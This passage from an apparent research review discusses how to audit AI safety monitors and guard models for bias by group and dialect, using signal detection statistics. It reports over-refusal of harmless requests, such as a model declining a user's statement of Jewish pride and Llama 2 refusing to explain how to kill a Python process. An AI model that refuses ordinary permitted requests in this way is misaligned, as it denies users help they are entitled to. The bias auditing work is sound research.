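n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false alarm rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 harmless messages per group. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700, although the rate doubles in both cases. The larger figure is the relevant one for a monitor like Claude Code's classifier, with its measured false alarm rate of 0.4%.

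These numbers cover only false alarms. Estimating d′ and c also requires real threats, which are usually scarcer. With 430 harmless messages and 100 threats per group, the difference in c between groups A and B would have a margin of error of about ±0.3, and the difference in d′ about ±0.6. The margin for d′ is always twice the margin for c, because the formula for c halves the same sampling error. Finding "no significant difference in d′" between two groups is therefore weak evidence for a pure threshold bias, since an audit of this size could easily miss a gap in sensitivity like the 0.61 between groups A and C.

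### Paired tests

Minimal pairs reduce the number of messages needed, provided that the analysis uses the pairing. Suppose an auditor writes 200 harmless messages, each with and without a cue:

| | Flagged without cue | Not flagged without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with cue | 8 | 12 |
| Not flagged with cue | 2 | 178 |

The false alarm rate is 10% with the cue and 5% without it. A test that treats the two versions as unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is not quite significant. McNemar's test excludes the 186 pairs in which the cue made no difference and uses only the 14 discordant pairs, in which the monitor flagged one version and not the other. If the cue had no effect, the monitor would be equally likely to flag either version in each discordant pair. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then be 1.3%, so the result is significant. *Policies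 Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs, and a standard approximation when there are more.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of language models that had answered the same benchmark questions, and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. The saving could be greater for minimal pairs, because their two versions are often almost identical.

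However, the power of the test depends on the number of discordant pairs, and a large audit can still have very few. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that its comparisons of 400 paired judgments needed 40 to 50 discordant pairs for adequate power, and tells readers not to take a non-significant result at that sample size as evidence that there is no effect. With five discordant pairs, the test can't reach significance even if all five go the same way, because the p-value would be 0.0625. A good guard that wrongly flags one harmless message in 200 might produce a single discordant pair in the audit above.

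One way to get more false alarms is to test monitors on harmless messages that look suspicious. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), four models predicted whether they would refuse a request and then received it in a fresh conversation. Their d′ was 2.4 to 3.5 overall but only 0.5 to 2.1 on requests they refused inconsistently. The human experiments also give us reason to look for bias on borderline messages like these. However, false alarm rates on such messages will be much higher than in ordinary use.

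McNemar's test on harmless pairs shows whether a cue raises false alarms, but the auditor also has to run threat pairs to find out why. If the cue also makes the monitor flag more threats, the pattern fits a lower threshold. If it makes the monitor flag fewer threats, the monitor has become worse at telling threats from harmless cases.

### Running the same prompt again

An auditor can't make up for having few prompts by running each one many times. A language model's temperature sets how randomly it picks its words, and at zero it picks the most likely word each time. Suppose a monitor at temperature zero flags one of 20 harmless prompts for the first group and two of 20 for the second. If the auditor runs every prompt 50 times and the answers never change, the monitor produces 50 flags in 1,000 runs for the first group and 100 in 1,000 for the second. Treating these runs as independent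 observations gives a p-value below 0.0001. But the whole difference still comes from one prompt, and the other 49 runs of it add no information.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) also uses the temperature-zero case to show that p-values become unreliable when repeats are counted as separate samples. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed made many models' answers less variable, but did not make all models deterministic. Neither this small variation nor a higher temperature makes repeated runs independent. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt three times, mostly at a temperature of 0.7, and Claude Opus 4.6 changed its decision in only 1% of cases, compared with 17% for MiniMax M2.5.

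Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistent a monitor is. The auditor can average the runs of each prompt and then count prompts, or use a method that treats all runs of one prompt as a cluster. Chen and colleagues did the latter, so their 4,551 judgments rest on 19 tasks. Laubrock used broader clusters, grouping every text derived from the same original. Fifty versions of a template that differ only in the name are not independent either, because they share whatever is odd about the template.

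### What system prompts change

In 2026, several researchers used signal detection theory to study what changes a language model's criterion and what changes its sensitivity. None of these studies varied demographic cues, so they can show how models respond to other changes in context, but not whether a model treats one group as more dangerous than another.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. They wrote eight families of prompts, such as instructions to answer directly when possible, to refuse harmful requests, or to ask when the user's intent was unclear. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to a detailed one with guidance for doubtful cases, and each level had three wordings.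 They gave thirteen models the same safe and unsafe requests under all 72 prompts, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm.

Prompt family affected the criterion much more than it affected sensitivity. The partial η² was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for d′. Partial η² is the share of variation a factor explains after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. All 13 models refused more readily under the "refuse" prompts, where c averaged 0.302, than under the "answer" prompts, where it averaged 0.553. By the formulas above, switching a model of average sensitivity from the "answer" prompts to the "refuse" prompts would raise false refusals from about 4% to 7% and correct refusals from about 74% to 81%.

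Clearer prompts also made the models more likely to refuse, with c falling from 0.506 to 0.363, but did not significantly affect d′. The choice of model had a very large effect on both measures.

The models' willingness to refuse changed partly because several of the prompts told them how willing to be. The more informative finding is that prompts asking for care didn't help the models discriminate. The "evidence" prompts, which told models not to guess when information was missing, gave a slightly lower d′ (2.25) than the "answer" prompts (2.46). If the same is true of threat monitors, rewriting the instructions might help group B but would probably do little for group C.

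There is less evidence for the most capable models. Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under each prompt, but the refusal analysis for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 28 to 30 requests because of the cost. All 13 models shared a set of 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests, so one unsafe request changes the hit rate by more than 12 percentage points. On this set, the effect on the criterion was still larger than the effect on sensitivity (0.215 against 0.060). But the estimates for individual models, such as 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, are too uncertain to rank the models.

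The labels are another weak point. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the responses into six types without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 responses, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help, meaning a limited answer or a safe alternative. The signal detection analysis also counts safe help as a non-refusal, so a model that answers a dangerous request with a safe alternative scores a miss. This could make a careful model look poor at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

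### What else moves the criterion

Chen and colleagues tested a task closer to monitoring. Five language models had to accept or reject another assistant's restaurant recommendations, using customer reviews as evidence. The recommendation and evidence stayed the same, and only the assistant's account of how carefully it had checked its work changed. A confident account made the models more likely to reject the recommendation. From no account to the most elaborate one, false alarms rose from 39% to 60% and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ went from 2.42 to 2.68. The models caught almost every error throughout, so d′ depends heavily on the correction for perfect scores, and its stability is less certain than the rise in false alarms. The effect varied a lot by model. Qwen3-Next 80B went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, while the two Claude models barely changed.

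A user's persistence can have a similar effect. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users disputed a model's answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly, with four kinds of pressure. For GPT-6 Luna Pro, c for giving in ranged from 1.08 when the user simply disagreed to −0.07 when the user kept insisting, while d′ stayed between 1.6 and 1.7 across all four kinds.

Dong and colleagues asked 44 open models whether using a given tool in a given situation was wise. Most were too reluctant to say yes. Sixteen of the models were also asked the reverse question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), and in four of them the reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "no". An auditor could check a monitor the same way, by asking both whether a message is a threat and whether it is harmless. A preference for one word would probably affect all groups alike, so it is more likely to distort c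 than the gap in c between groups.

Laubrock's study bears most directly on group bias, because it varied the base rate given to the models. The prompt put the share of AI-written texts at either 20% or 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures, so the criterion could not shift. The average shift across all 72 was 1.19, more than three times the gap between groups A and B. Sensitivity changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction.

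The models didn't use the base rate well. Changing it from 20% to 80% should shift the log-odds of each answer by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8), which is 2.77. Models with only pretraining shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount. After further training as assistants, five of the six shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount, although the size depended on the wording. If a monitor has learned from its training data that messages mentioning a certain group are more often threats, the mention might act like an unstated base rate, lowering the criterion for that group without changing sensitivity. This is a guess about the mechanism, and testing it would require varying the group.

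Changing a model's temperature leaves its evidence unchanged but can shift both its criterion and its measured sensitivity. In 168,000 trials at seven temperatures, Cacioli found that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased c and also increased the AUC by 0.07 to 0.15, even though the models had learned nothing new and their accuracy fell. A higher temperature changes which answer the model gives as well as how it judges that answer. Instructions to be cautious shifted the criterion only slightly and reduced sensitivity, which doesn't fit neatly with Gupta and Tanwisuth's results. The tasks were different and Cacioli's models were small, so it is hard to say which results apply to monitors. In the meantime, an auditor comparing two groups should use the same system prompt and temperature for both.

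## Do monitors flag a message more often when it names a group?

Guard models flag web sentences about women and transgender people more often than sentences about men and cisgender people, but much of that difference could come from what else the sentences say. Most differences in false alarms shrink when researchers change only the group's name. The clearest remaining gap is that some models miss hateful statements about women that they catch when the target is another group.

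### Flag rates on web sentences

Stranisci and colleagues found the largest gaps when they gave three guard models sentences from the public web. The table shows the share of sentences each guard flagged, and the last row shows the share containing a word from the blocklist of sexual vocabulary.

| | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
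| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |
| Sexual-word blocklist | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |

All three guards flagged messages naming women more often than messages naming men, and messages naming transgender people more often than messages naming cisgender people, even though the guards come from different organizations and define harm differently. (For Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counts as a flag.) Stranisci and colleagues conclude that such systems over-flag messages naming marginalized groups.

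The last row suggests another explanation. A blocklist only matches words, and it produced almost the same pattern as the guards. Perhaps the web sentences about women and transgender people were more often sexual. (The blocklist isn't a perfect control, because lists of this kind can contain identity terms.)

The choice of sentences makes this more likely. Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had already caught. The filters, of the kind developers use to remove text from training data, were the sexual-word blocklist, a list of slurs and two toxicity classifiers. A sentence about a man might have entered the sample because of a slur, and a sentence about a woman because of a sexual word. Guards that react more strongly to sexual words than to slurs would then flag more of the sentences about women, even if they ignored gender.

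To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose Llama Guard ignored gender, flagged a fixed share of the sentences with a blocklisted word and flagged none of the others. To match its 19.4% rate for men, it would have to flag 41% of the sentences with such a word (0.194/0.473). It would then flag 25.2% of the sentences about women (0.41 × 0.614), which would explain about half of the gap between the rate for men and the observed 30.1% for women. The same calculation gives 40.6% for MD-Judge and 54.6% for Qwen3Guard, close to their actual rates for women, and could account for their whole transgender gap. These are upper limits, since real guards also flag sentences without a blocklisted word. But the rest of the gap could also come from differences in content, because a sentence with a sexual word can be anything from medical advice to pornography.

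A flag rate also depends on how many of the sentences are unsafe, so it can differ between groups even when the false alarm rate is the same. For example, a guard might catch 90% of unsafe sentences and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, regardless of group. If 17% of the sentences about men and 30% of those about women were unsafe, it would flag about 19% of the sentences about men and 30% of those about women. Llama Guard's gap could therefore appear without any bias.

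The most extreme result is the strongest reason to suspect that sentences naming different groups also differ in their other content. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central America, compared with 26.2% for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% of the Central America sentences, and MD-Judge flagged 65.9%. But 99.3% of these sentences also contained a word from the sexual blocklist, and only 0.2% contained a listed slur. The word "Honduran" alone is unlikely to make a guard flag nearly everything. Most of these sentences probably came from sexual content, perhaps on a small number of websites.

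An association with danger doesn't easily explain the flag rates for other regions either. Llama Guard flagged only 7.5% of the sentences that mention Western Asia, a United Nations region that includes Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria. If it associated the Middle East with terrorism, it should have flagged more of them. The low rate is evidence against reading the regional gaps as a kind of shooter bias, but the guard could still be biased, because these sentences may have been unusually harmless.

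Many of the flags had nothing to do with threats. On another 257,210 sentences that no filter had caught, 69% of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, and 7% were for indiscriminate weapons.

### What two annotators would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of the text that guards had flagged. This doesn't necessarily mean that more than nine in ten flags were false alarms.

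That reading overstates the result. The researchers chose many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, so the flags in the sample were probably more doubtful than usual. They also asked the students whether they would remove the document, and told them to weigh the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. Someone can agree that an advertisement for escorts is sexual content and still want to keep it, and the reasons recorded in the annotations include keeping sex workers visible. Agreement between the two students was moderate (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

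The result shows that a guard's "unsafe" label means something very different from a reader's judgment that a message "should be removed." It can't show whether guards make more mistakes about women than about men, because that would require comparing the students' answers by group.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured actual false alarm rates on text that already had labels. Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. Hu also asked six general-purpose models to act as moderators. One benchmark was a sample of human-rated statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups. On 100 harmless statements from that sample, the models' false alarm rates ranged from 1% for OLMo 2 7B to 94% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B even flagged a sentence about how hard and how freeing it was to come out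 to one's parents. OLMo also missed 72% of the toxic statements, so its low false alarm rate doesn't make it a good moderator.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects too. On harmless prompts that look risky, Llama's false alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Hu doesn't break the errors down by group, so we can't tell which groups are most affected. The results do show that a general-purpose model can be a very poor moderator for everyone, and that the choice of model or prompt can change error rates by far more than the gaps between groups.

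### Changing only the group's name

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) held the topic fixed. It used HateCheck, a published set of short, labeled test sentences, and selected 421 templates that exist in the same form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. Four language models from Chinese developers classified every version as hateful or not.

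For each group, Wang and Song calculated an excess error:

excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − mean error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the six versions about other groups, that template adds 1 to the women's total before averaging. If it misses all seven, the template adds nothing, because the sentence was hard to catch regardless of the group it named. The table shows the results for hateful statements about women, in percentage points.

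| Model | Excess misses for women | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. No model clearly missed hate against any other group more often. Accuracy on the full set, averaged over hateful and harmless cases, was about 95% to 97% for all four models, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy wouldn't have noticed the problem.

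GLM's false alarms, however, did vary by group. On the full HateCheck set, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, a gap of at least 6.8 points. On the matched templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points.

Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms in the raw figure involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or neutral way. HateCheck has reclaimed slurs for only some groups, so they raise the false alarm rate only for those groups. The matched templates leave them out, so they can't explain the remaining excess of 3.6 points. That excess amounts to only three or four of the 96 harmless templates, and its interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8, so it could be trivial or fairly serious.

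Wang and Song attribute errors on reclaimed slurs to the benchmark's composition, which correctly explains the gap. But a Black user whose joke with a friend gets flagged is still worse off than a user whose group has no reclaimed slur. These errors are caused by vocabulary rather than by naming the group, so they are more like the effects of dialect than those of an explicit cue.

The test used only 96 harmless templates, so it could also have missed small differences in false alarms. This makes the misses about women hard to explain. Hy4's excess false alarm rate for women was −0.3 points and DeepSeek's was zero, which looks more like poorer sensitivity than a higher criterion for flagging. But a higher criterion could have reduced false alarms by too little for the test to detect.

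Three other features limit the comparison with Stranisci and colleagues. Wang and Song prompted general-purpose models rather than testing guard models. They compared seven protected groups with one another but not with men, White people or a version that names no group, so their results don't show whether naming a group raises the flag rate. Finally, the group in HateCheck is the target of the hostility, while the man in the shooting task was the suspect. Flagging hate against Muslims on less evidence protects them, whereas flagging threats from Muslims on less evidence treats them as suspects, and a model could easily do one without the other.

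### The reasons the models gave

Each model also had to give a short reason for its verdict, so Wang and Song could compare its reasons for different versions of the same sentence. They searched the reasons for appeals to protected status, such as a statement that the sentence attacked people "as a group", and for statements that the sentence was personal or did not target a group.

Hy4 missed the hateful message "I really can't stand women like you" and called it "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the same template was about trans people, Hy4 called it "strong aversion toward transgender individuals as a group". This contrast between an individual and a group appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which Hy4 missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups. It appeared in nine of 16 such templates for DeepSeek and four of six for GLM.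 Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the gap in detection between women and other groups.

This is weaker evidence about the cause than it seems. A model that has just answered "not hateful" needs a reason consistent with that answer, and the obvious one is that the sentence doesn't attack a group. Language models' explanations also don't always reflect how they reached their answers. The contrast still suggests what kind of mistake to look for, because the models could have called the sentences jokes or quotations but usually called them personal.

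The models' distinction makes some sense in some templates. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone whose name the speaker doesn't know, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, which makes a threat sound more like it was motivated by identity. HateCheck labels both threats hateful. A monitor for violence should flag both, but the models were asked only about hate speech, and a reader might reasonably be less sure that the threat against the woman was an attack on women.

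A similar difficulty arose when Hy4 treated a sentence about immigrants in government ruining the country as political commentary on immigration policy. Immigration is a policy question in a way that being disabled is not, so replacing one group with another can change what a sentence could plausibly mean, even if the other words stay the same.

### Refusals of harmless and harmful requests

Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless messages that name a group. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks and used two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, to judge the responses. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.61% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 11.52% of those about Latinos and 16.32% of those about Jewish people. When one user wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish, a related model, Llama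 3 8B, replied that it couldn't give a response that might seem discriminatory.

That refusal is plainly a mistake, and it's hard to see what could have caused it other than the subject of Judaism. The group averages are harder to interpret, because the study used different prompts for Jewish people and for Latinos. Harmless statements about Jewish people might mention persecution more often, for instance. Al Hasan and Biswas adjust some of their comparisons for the share of toxic prompts about each group, but this can't correct for differences among the harmless ones. They also used the full ToxiGen collection, including statements that no person had rated, so some of the "harmless" prompts may be mislabeled.

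The choice of model again made a much larger difference. On the same harmless prompts, the overall refusal rate ranged from 0.64% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 50.04% for Airavata, a model from India. Some refusals have nothing to do with social groups. For example, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, on the grounds that it couldn't help harm a living being.

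Llama 3.1 8B also shows why refusals are a poor substitute for flags. As a chatbot, it refused fewer than one in ten harmless ToxiGen prompts. When Hu asked it to act as a moderator, it flagged 94 out of 100 harmless ToxiGen statements.

When a request is harmful, a refusal counts as a correct detection. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) turned harmful requests from an existing dataset, WildGuardMix, into 800 templates and filled them with 41 groups. One template asked for an essay arguing that a group shouldn't hold important jobs. They tested three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models generally refused more often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans, Jews or Muslims than when it was men, Americans or Taoists, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

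Khorramrouz and Levy call this selective refusal bias. Every request was harmful, so an ideal model would refuse them all, and groups with lower refusal rates are less protected. Across the models, requests to attack women or men had the lowest refusal rates of any gender category. This is consistent with the excess misses that Wang and Song found a year later in different models.

Some of the differences are arguably defensible, because a model may be more careful about a group when the request is likelier to cause harm. An essay blaming Jews for the world's conflicts repeats a conspiracy theory with a long and murderous history, while the same essay about Taoists would mostly confuse its readers. This defense doesn't justify writing the essay about Taoists, and it is weaker for women, who are also often attacked.

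Together, the two refusal studies suggest that models have a lower threshold for refusing requests about Jewish people. Models refused more of the harmful requests about them and more of the harmless ones. But this is only a hint, because the studies used different models and prompts.

### The markedness problem

Even a test that changes only the group's name also changes how common the phrase is. English speakers often say "Black president" but rarely "White president", because in much American writing a president without a stated race is White by default. Linguists call the stated form marked and the default form unmarked.

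In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found signs that this distorts measurements of bias. They inserted racial terms into three sets of templates and had language models label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. One template described a cartoonist of a given race as a person who draws cartoons or comics, a neutral description whatever the race.

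On one set of templates, most of the ten models the researchers trained for the task were more likely to mistake positive or neutral sentences for negative ones if the sentences mentioned White people. On the neutral job descriptions, all ten were less likely to give a positive label to White workers than to workers of other races. In several models, the errors for White people closely resembled those for African Americans. Six models given the task as a prompt, without this training, produced broadly similar results.

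Kohankhaki and colleagues think it more likely that the models are reacting to an unusual phrase than that they are prejudiced against White people. They found similar irregularities for the default groups in gender and sexuality, which supports this explanation. But they haven't shown that the unusual phrasing is the cause. Showing this would probably require training a model from scratch on text that states everyone's race equally often, and then repeating the test.

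The task was classifying sentiment rather than threats, and most of the models were small. But if threat monitors have the same weakness, a standard audit could miss a real bias. For example, "Black" might raise a monitor's false alarm rate because of a stereotype, while "White" raises it by the same amount because the phrase is unusual. An auditor comparing the two would find no difference and wrongly conclude that race had no effect.

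Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest testing marked and unmarked versions of the same text. For the fireworks message, an auditor could write one version that mentions no religion, one from a Christian and one from a Muslim. A guard might wrongly flag 2%, 5% and 6% of such messages respectively. If the auditor compared only the Christian and Muslim versions, the one-point gap would suggest that religion hardly matters. If they compared only the Muslim version with the one that mentions no religion, the four-point gap would suggest a strong bias against Muslims. Comparing all three would show that mentioning Christianity adds three points and mentioning Islam adds four.

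Adding a version with an irrelevant detail, such as "I'm left-handed", would also help. If this detail raised the false alarm rate by three points too, the guard would probably be reacting to any unexpected personal detail, not to religion.

The unmarked version is an imperfect baseline. A message that mentions no religion could come from anyone, so it doesn't stand for Christians alone, and an auditor may not know which group a model treats as the default. The auditor can instead use text by people who have stated their group elsewhere, so that the message itself doesn't have to name it. But different people write different messages, so the auditor loses the minimal pair.

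## Do dialect and user profiles change what gets flagged or refused?

Dialect changes what some monitors flag, but whether they flag more or less depends on both the dialect and the monitor. One filter for image requests raised false alarms twice as often in African American English as in standard English, but half as often in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation model missed harmful requests slightly more often when they were in dialect. Users who state an identity can also change how often a chatbot refuses, but many of those refusals have little to do with danger.

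### Early findings on African American English

African American English, a dialect that many African Americans use, differs from standard English in grammar and vocabulary. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on tweets labeled by crowdworkers. One classifier called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of White users. It also missed a smaller share of the offensive tweets in African American English (1.1% against 7.9%), which suggests that it had a lower threshold for calling tweets in the dialect offensive. The labels were part of the problem. When a new group of annotators was told which dialect a tweet was in, they were less likely to rate it as offensive to anyone.

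Language models later showed a less visible form of this bias. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) gave 12 models texts in African American or standard English and asked about the person who wrote them, without mentioning race. The models were more likely to suggest convicting speakers of African American English and to choose the death penalty for a hypothetical murderer whose statement was in the dialect. When asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. A test that names the group could therefore miss bias triggered by dialect.

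Differences in refusal rates between dialects can persist after training meant to make a model treat the dialects alike. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused often enough to matter. After this training, it still refused 5.46% of the prompts in African American English and 2.85% of those in standard English.

### Three filters and five dialects

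*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), the most detailed recent audit, tested filters for image generators. It began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,216 describing harmful pictures and 2,400 describing harmless ones. GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into African American English, Chicano English (a variety influenced by Spanish), Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 dialect prompts, each paired with its original.

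Three filters then checked the text of every prompt. NSFW-T is a small open classifier that flags any prompt scoring above 0.5. LatentGuard flags prompts that are too similar to any concept on a list of harmful concepts. The third was OpenAI's moderation model.

The table shows the results for NSFW-T. Kim and colleagues published the hit rates and false alarm rates; d′ and c are new calculations from those rates.

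| Dialect | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.62% | 15.58% | 1.58 | 0.22 |
| African American | 88.09% | 32.37% | 1.64 | −0.36 |
| Chicano | 76.13% | 43.75% | 0.87 | −0.28 |
| Singaporean | 74.06% | 21.29% | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| Indian | 69.41% | 15.70% | 1.51 | 0.25 |
| Jamaican | 73.24% | 8.04% | 2.02 | 0.39 |

African American English shifted almost nothing but the filter's criterion. The filter distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as in standard English but flagged prompts on much less evidence, like the students who played the shooting game. The difference in c was 0.58, with a margin of error of about ±0.06, and the small difference in d′ was well within its margin of about ±0.12. Both margins treat the two sets of prompts as separate samples.

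This reading assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are equally spread out. If the harmless scores were only 0.6 times as spread out as the harmful ones, the adjusted measure d_a would be 1.76 for African American English and 1.43 for standard English. The filter would then be better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in African American English than in standard English, but it would still flag African American English much more readily.

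The criterion was also lower for Chicano English, but sensitivity was much lower too, so raising the threshold would work less well than for African American English. Under the equal-spread formulas, raising the threshold for African American English by 0.58 would reduce false alarms to about 15% and leave the hit rate at about 73%, close to the results for standard English. For Chicano English, reducing false alarms to 15.58% would cut the hit rate to about 44%.

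Jamaican English is the clearest exception. The filter raised about half as many false alarms as it did in standard English and caught slightly more of the harmful prompts. Someone who tested only this dialect might have concluded that NSFW-T favors people who don't write in standard English.

### Two filters with different errors

LatentGuard also showed a nearly pure criterion shift in African American English. Its hit rate rose from 37.27% to 52.39% and its false alarm rate from 3.79% to 8.08%. By the same calculation, d′ barely changed (1.45 to 1.46), while c fell from 1.05 to 0.67.

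LatentGuard caught more of the harmful prompts in this dialect, but it also raised twice as many false alarms. Kim and colleagues say that it "over-flags" the harmful prompts, which is an odd description because harmful prompts should be flagged.

OpenAI's moderation model, by contrast, flagged 30.01% of the harmful prompts in standard English but only 26.90% in African American English and 25.41% in Jamaican English. It also flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each variety, so few that a difference of one or two would noticeably change d′. That is too few false alarms to tell whether the model needed more evidence before flagging dialect prompts or was worse at recognizing harm in them.

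The same model also missed more in regional varieties of other languages. Its hit rate fell from 31.86% in standard German to 24.14% in Bavarian, and from 27.71% in standard Arabic to 25.23% in Egyptian Arabic. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports that specialized guard models did worse than general-purpose models in African languages, by over-refusing or missing harm.

The audit also tested guardrails that change the picture instead of flagging the prompt. One, PromptGuard, adds a safety instruction to the encoded text before the picture is generated. Kim and colleagues found that this made harmless pictures match the original request much less well for about 20% of standard prompts, 44% of those in African American English and 50% of those in Chicano English. With a second guardrail, which steers the generation process itself, the share stayed below 1% in all five dialects. The measure is rough because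 a picture can drift from the request for reasons other than censorship. Without any guardrail, dialect barely changed how harmful two image classifiers rated the pictures, so the generator probably wasn't the main source of the difference.

### The typo control

Dialect text is unusual to a classifier trained mostly on standard English, and NSFW-T might flag anything unfamiliar. To test this, Kim and colleagues inserted random typos into each standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured distance with CLIP, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They averaged the results over five sets of random typos.

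Typos had almost no effect on NSFW-T's false alarm rate, so the filter was evidently reacting to something more specific in the dialects than unfamiliar spelling. African American English raised the rate by 16.79 points, compared with 0.03 points for typos matched to that dialect. Chicano English raised it by 28.17 points, while its matched typos lowered it by 0.12.

The typo control is less favorable to the other half of the argument. Typos matched to African American English raised LatentGuard's false alarm rate by 3.09 points, most of the 4.29-point rise seen with the dialect itself. But the typos lowered its hit rate by 3.64 points, while the dialect raised it by 15.12. Calculated from these shifts, LatentGuard's d′ with typos would be 1.06 and its c would be 0.95. Typos make the filter worse at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, while African American English makes it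 more likely to flag both.

Unfamiliar text could explain a good part of the extra misses by OpenAI's model. Typos alone accounted for 1.16 of the 3.11 points it lost in African American English and 2.79 of the 4.60 points it lost in Jamaican English.

Kim and colleagues take the near-zero effect of Indian English on NSFW-T as evidence that the filter isn't penalizing unfamiliar grammar. This evidence is weaker than it might seem, because the translations probably introduced little unfamiliar grammar. The harmful prompts in Indian English had a CLIP similarity of 0.97 to the originals, where 1 would mean no measured change. The control also matches typos to dialect forms by CLIP distance, but NSFW-T is built on a different language model, which may respond differently to the two.

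### What else the translations changed

No native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Instead, Kim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them back into standard English and compared the results with the originals. OpenAI's moderation model gave the same verdict on 98.9% of the pairs, and a language model trained to compare meanings judged 98.5% of them to have the same content. These results make a large change in meaning unlikely, but they don't show that anyone would write the prompts this way. Translating the prompts back could also remove exaggerated dialect, so the comparison could miss it.

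The NSFW-T filter may have reacted to casual writing or missing photographic terms, neither of which is specific to Chicano English. One harmless prompt described a little girl at a table with pizza and ended with "indoor candid food portrait". NSFW-T scored it 0.07. The Chicano English version, with "lil girl sittin at the dinner table", scored 0.90, but it also replaced the photographic phrase with "inside the house". Another version described the lights on a train as "all glowing and stuff". A fairer comparison would include a casual version in standard English.

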